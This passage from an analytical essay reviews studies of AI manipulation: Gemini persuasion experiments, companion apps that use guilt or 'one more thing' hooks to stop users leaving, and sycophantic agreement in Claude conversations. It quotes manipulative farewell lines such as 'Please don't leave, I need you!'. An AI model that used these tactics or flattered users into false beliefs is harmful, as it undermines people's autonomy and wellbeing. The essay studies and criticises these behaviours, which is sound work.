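| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: money committed | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: money committed | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
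| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: money committed | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

An odds ratio is the odds of a result in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the number of people who had the result divided by the number who did not. Among participants who already leaned towards the favoured fund, 316 strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative Gemini and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among those who saw the cards instead, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio was 4.76, the largest effect in the study.

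Gemini changed people's views most in finance and least in health. It also led more people to stake real money in finance, but in policy and health the differences in money were small enough to be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds, which would be a benefit rather than a harm. In health, participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards also imitated focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison.

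Results in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more likely to commit money. A test that measured only beliefs would therefore have underestimated the effect on their behaviour. A developer that tests a chatbot on Americans can't assume that the results hold elsewhere.

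### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet participants in the two groups changed their views, signed petitions and gave money about equally often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how much it influences people.

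The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for policy, the only domain where the researchers measured cue rates, because they had not checked their automated judge on the others. In finance and health, the orders to manipulate did significantly change three of the eight outcomes. For example, 55% of participants who opposed the favoured supplement reversed their preference when Gemini was ordered to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. The study has no cue rates for health, so it cannot show whether manipulative cues caused that difference or the orders changed the conversation in some other way.

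Individual cues also had mixed results. Participants were less likely to change their views in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned outsiders or made participants doubt their surroundings. Guilt may not have caused the resistance, since Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already refusing. The researchers also tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

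The cue rates are approximate. The judge was right about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set of mostly borderline cases. People did not agree about such cases either. On a scale where zero means no better than chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with ordinary raters. The gap between 30% and 9% is too large to dismiss, but a regulator should not treat a change from 9% to 7% as proof that a model has improved.

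### What the conditions reveal about deployers

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but neither of their measures tests for deliberation. In the explicit condition, the deliberation was the experimenters' own, because they wrote the instructions. A deployer is in the same position when it writes a system prompt. If a brand owner tells its chatbot to frighten customers into buying, an investigator can read the prompt and doesn't need a theory of whether machines have intentions.

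The other condition resembles a more common deployment, in which the deployer tells its chatbot to promote a product and forbids it to deceive anyone. This deployer could truthfully deny having asked for manipulation. But if 8.8% of replies contain a cue, and replies are independent, a conversation with five replies has a 37% chance of containing at least one cue. The real chance is probably somewhat different, since cues may cluster in particular conversations. Even so, a deployer that gives a model a hidden sales goal can now foresee some manipulation, and its instruction not to deceive is weak evidence that it took enough care.

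Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users, which provide the closest comparison for a developer that gave its model no persuasive goal. When Gemini's only task was to help the user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The last two rates are more than double those with real people, so the 1.9% may also be too high. The experiments didn't cover companionship, which Akbulut and colleagues name as a context for further work.

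### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

Their figure of 37% is the average for five apps, which ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as support for the idea that design intent influences how an app behaves. One app is weak evidence, since Flourish may differ from the others in many ways. But it shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating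 them, which would help a plaintiff who has to prove that a safer design was available.

In De Freitas and colleagues' main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

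| Jessie's reply | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

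All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The increase of up to 14 times looks large partly because people who received a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective line added 82 seconds. The line closest to the guilt-inducing goodbye added 26 seconds, far less than the six minutes in the invented example. Someone who has confided in a companion for months might feel more obliged to stay than a paid participant who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

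Participants also rated how they had felt when reading the reply. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent, often to tell Jessie off. Guilt did not explain the effect of any of the lines. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative line, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who reassured Jessie that "You have been more than enough."

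These findings complicate the goodbye example. If people stay because they are annoyed or polite, then under Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test their guilt is a side effect rather than the chatbot's means of keeping them. A regulator would still have good reason to object, because the line keeps people in a conversation they are trying to end. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time either, so the developer could not defend the longer sessions by saying users were having fun.

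In a follow-up, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the exchanges. They considered all five lines more manipulative than a neutral reply. Begging and the description of grabbing the user's arm made people more inclined to abandon the app, criticise it publicly and hold the company liable. The hint about "one more thing" had none of these effects, though it had kept people talking the longest. A company that relies on complaints to find manipulative lines might therefore miss the most effective one.

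In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. None of the experiments tracked participants afterwards or measured whether staying in the conversation longer harmed them.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines a user as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition depends on what happens to the user, so it applies even if nobody tried to influence her.

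A transcript seldom reveals a user's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each type of disempowerment. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort someone's view of reality, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any type was concentrated in conversations on personal matters, appearing in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

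They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users had adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, or about 270, users regretted an action they had taken with Claude's help, such as sending a message it had written. Some of them said "it wasn't me". Tarsney's standard asks what people would endorse with better information and time to think. This kind of regret is useful evidence when applying that standard, because these users had reconsidered and rejected what they did.

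There was often no sign of anyone steering the user. In a typical case of distorted reality, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Invented information was much less common than agreement. A rule that requires a manipulator with a goal would be hard to apply to such a conversation, even though the user may end up worse off than someone who was guilt-tripped.

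Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own, and these users often expressed regret. A developer that trains on approval could therefore reward behaviour that misleads people, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. However, Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies to test a model that scores replies for use in training, and its scores neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised such replies.

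The analysis has no comparison group, so it can't establish that Claude made anyone worse off. Someone who believes the police are stalking her might have found encouragement elsewhere. The researchers also examined each conversation separately and could not follow a user over time. They say their rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret taking advice never return to tell the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That test is lenient on a four-level scale, because rating moderate potential as severe would still pass.

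The method would probably also overlook the guilt-inducing goodbyes. A user who stays for six minutes because she feels guilty has not delegated a decision or asked for a moral verdict. The researchers might count her as emotionally attached to the chatbot, but they treat attachment as a risk factor rather than a harm.

### Why a change of mind does not prove manipulation

An AI system can be very persuasive without any evidence that it manipulates people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts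 chose the issue, researched it in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

The researchers traced the advantage to how much information AI systems can supply quickly. When they made an AI system write at human speed and length, coached experts could match it. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

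An efficacy measure like Google DeepMind's shows whether an AI changed people's beliefs or behaviour, but to establish manipulation, an assessor also needs evidence of how the change came about. The measure counts a voter who changed her mind because she learned relevant facts the same as one whom the model frightened into it, though the first has no obvious complaint. Similarly, it counts a donor who gave £5 to a children's charity because the AI encouraged her to, but she may be quite happy about it the next day.

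The finding about information doesn't completely clear the AI systems, because a large quantity of information can still be false or one-sided, and someone who receives ten claims in a few seconds may have no time to check them. An assessor would have to examine whether the claims were accurate and whether people understood them or gave in because they couldn't keep up.

One way to isolate manipulation is to compare two versions of the same model that pursue the same goal, with one limited to honest arguments. Google DeepMind's conditions come fairly close. In the policy experiments, 31% of opponents reversed their view after reading the cards, compared with 46% after talking to Gemini when it was given only a goal and 49% when it was told to manipulate. Most of the effect therefore appeared without the instruction to manipulate. The comparison is imperfect because the supposedly honest,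 goal-only version still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies.

Experimenters can also tell participants afterwards how the model tried to influence them, give them accurate information, and ask whether they still hold their new view. This separates the two kinds of influence better than a single measurement of belief could if most people who learned useful facts keep their view and most who received false promises abandon it.

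### From results to decisions

Companies and regulators still have to decide how much influence is too much. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The focus is on strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

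The Code requires each signatory to define measurable levels of risk and explain which it considers acceptable, but sets no numerical limit itself. This leaves room for methods to improve, but it also lets each company choose both the test and the result that counts as passing.

Google DeepMind set a critical level for harmful manipulation in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe dangers. A model reaches this level if it could be used to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company described the level as exploratory and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

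The threshold depends on what the model is capable of and doesn't require proof that the model or its developer intends anything. Efficacy is therefore more relevant to it than propensity. A model that hardly ever manipulates people could reach the threshold if it did so very effectively when asked. The companion chatbot could use guilt in a third of its farewells, seriously harm 400 people as a result, and still be nowhere near the threshold, so a framework for preventing catastrophes can't replace consumer protection.

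It is also unclear how an experimental result translates into "severe scale". An odds ratio of 4.76 for how people divide an imaginary £1,000 is a large effect, but we can't infer from it how many people would give up their savings on a chatbot's advice. Participants risked losing about 50p of a real bonus. People may be much more careful with their pensions, or more vulnerable after months with an adviser they trust.

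Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of harm falls short of the "significant harm" in Article 5 of the AI Act, explaining that researchers can't ethically cause people serious harm knowingly to find out whether a model would. They also argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, which is plausible for elections but less so for sleep. Article 5 also covers harm that is reasonably likely, which narrows the legal gap. A regulator could use an experiment to show that a technique changes behaviour, then use medical or financial evidence to show that the changed behaviour tends to hurt people. Each step adds uncertainty, particularly if the people in the experiment differ from the people at risk.

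Rare harms would be difficult to measure even without the ethical problem. Suppose, as before, that 4,000 of the companion app's 2 million users would come to serious harm anyway and that guilt raises the number to 4,400, so the risk rises from 0.20% to 0.22%. Researchers would need about 820,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No university could recruit that many, and Google DeepMind's nine experiments had just over 10,000 participants in total.

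The developer has enough users to run the experiment, and it could do so more acceptably by removing appeals to guilt from half of the conversations instead of adding them. But a suspicion of serious harm strong enough to justify this trial would also justify removing them from every conversation.
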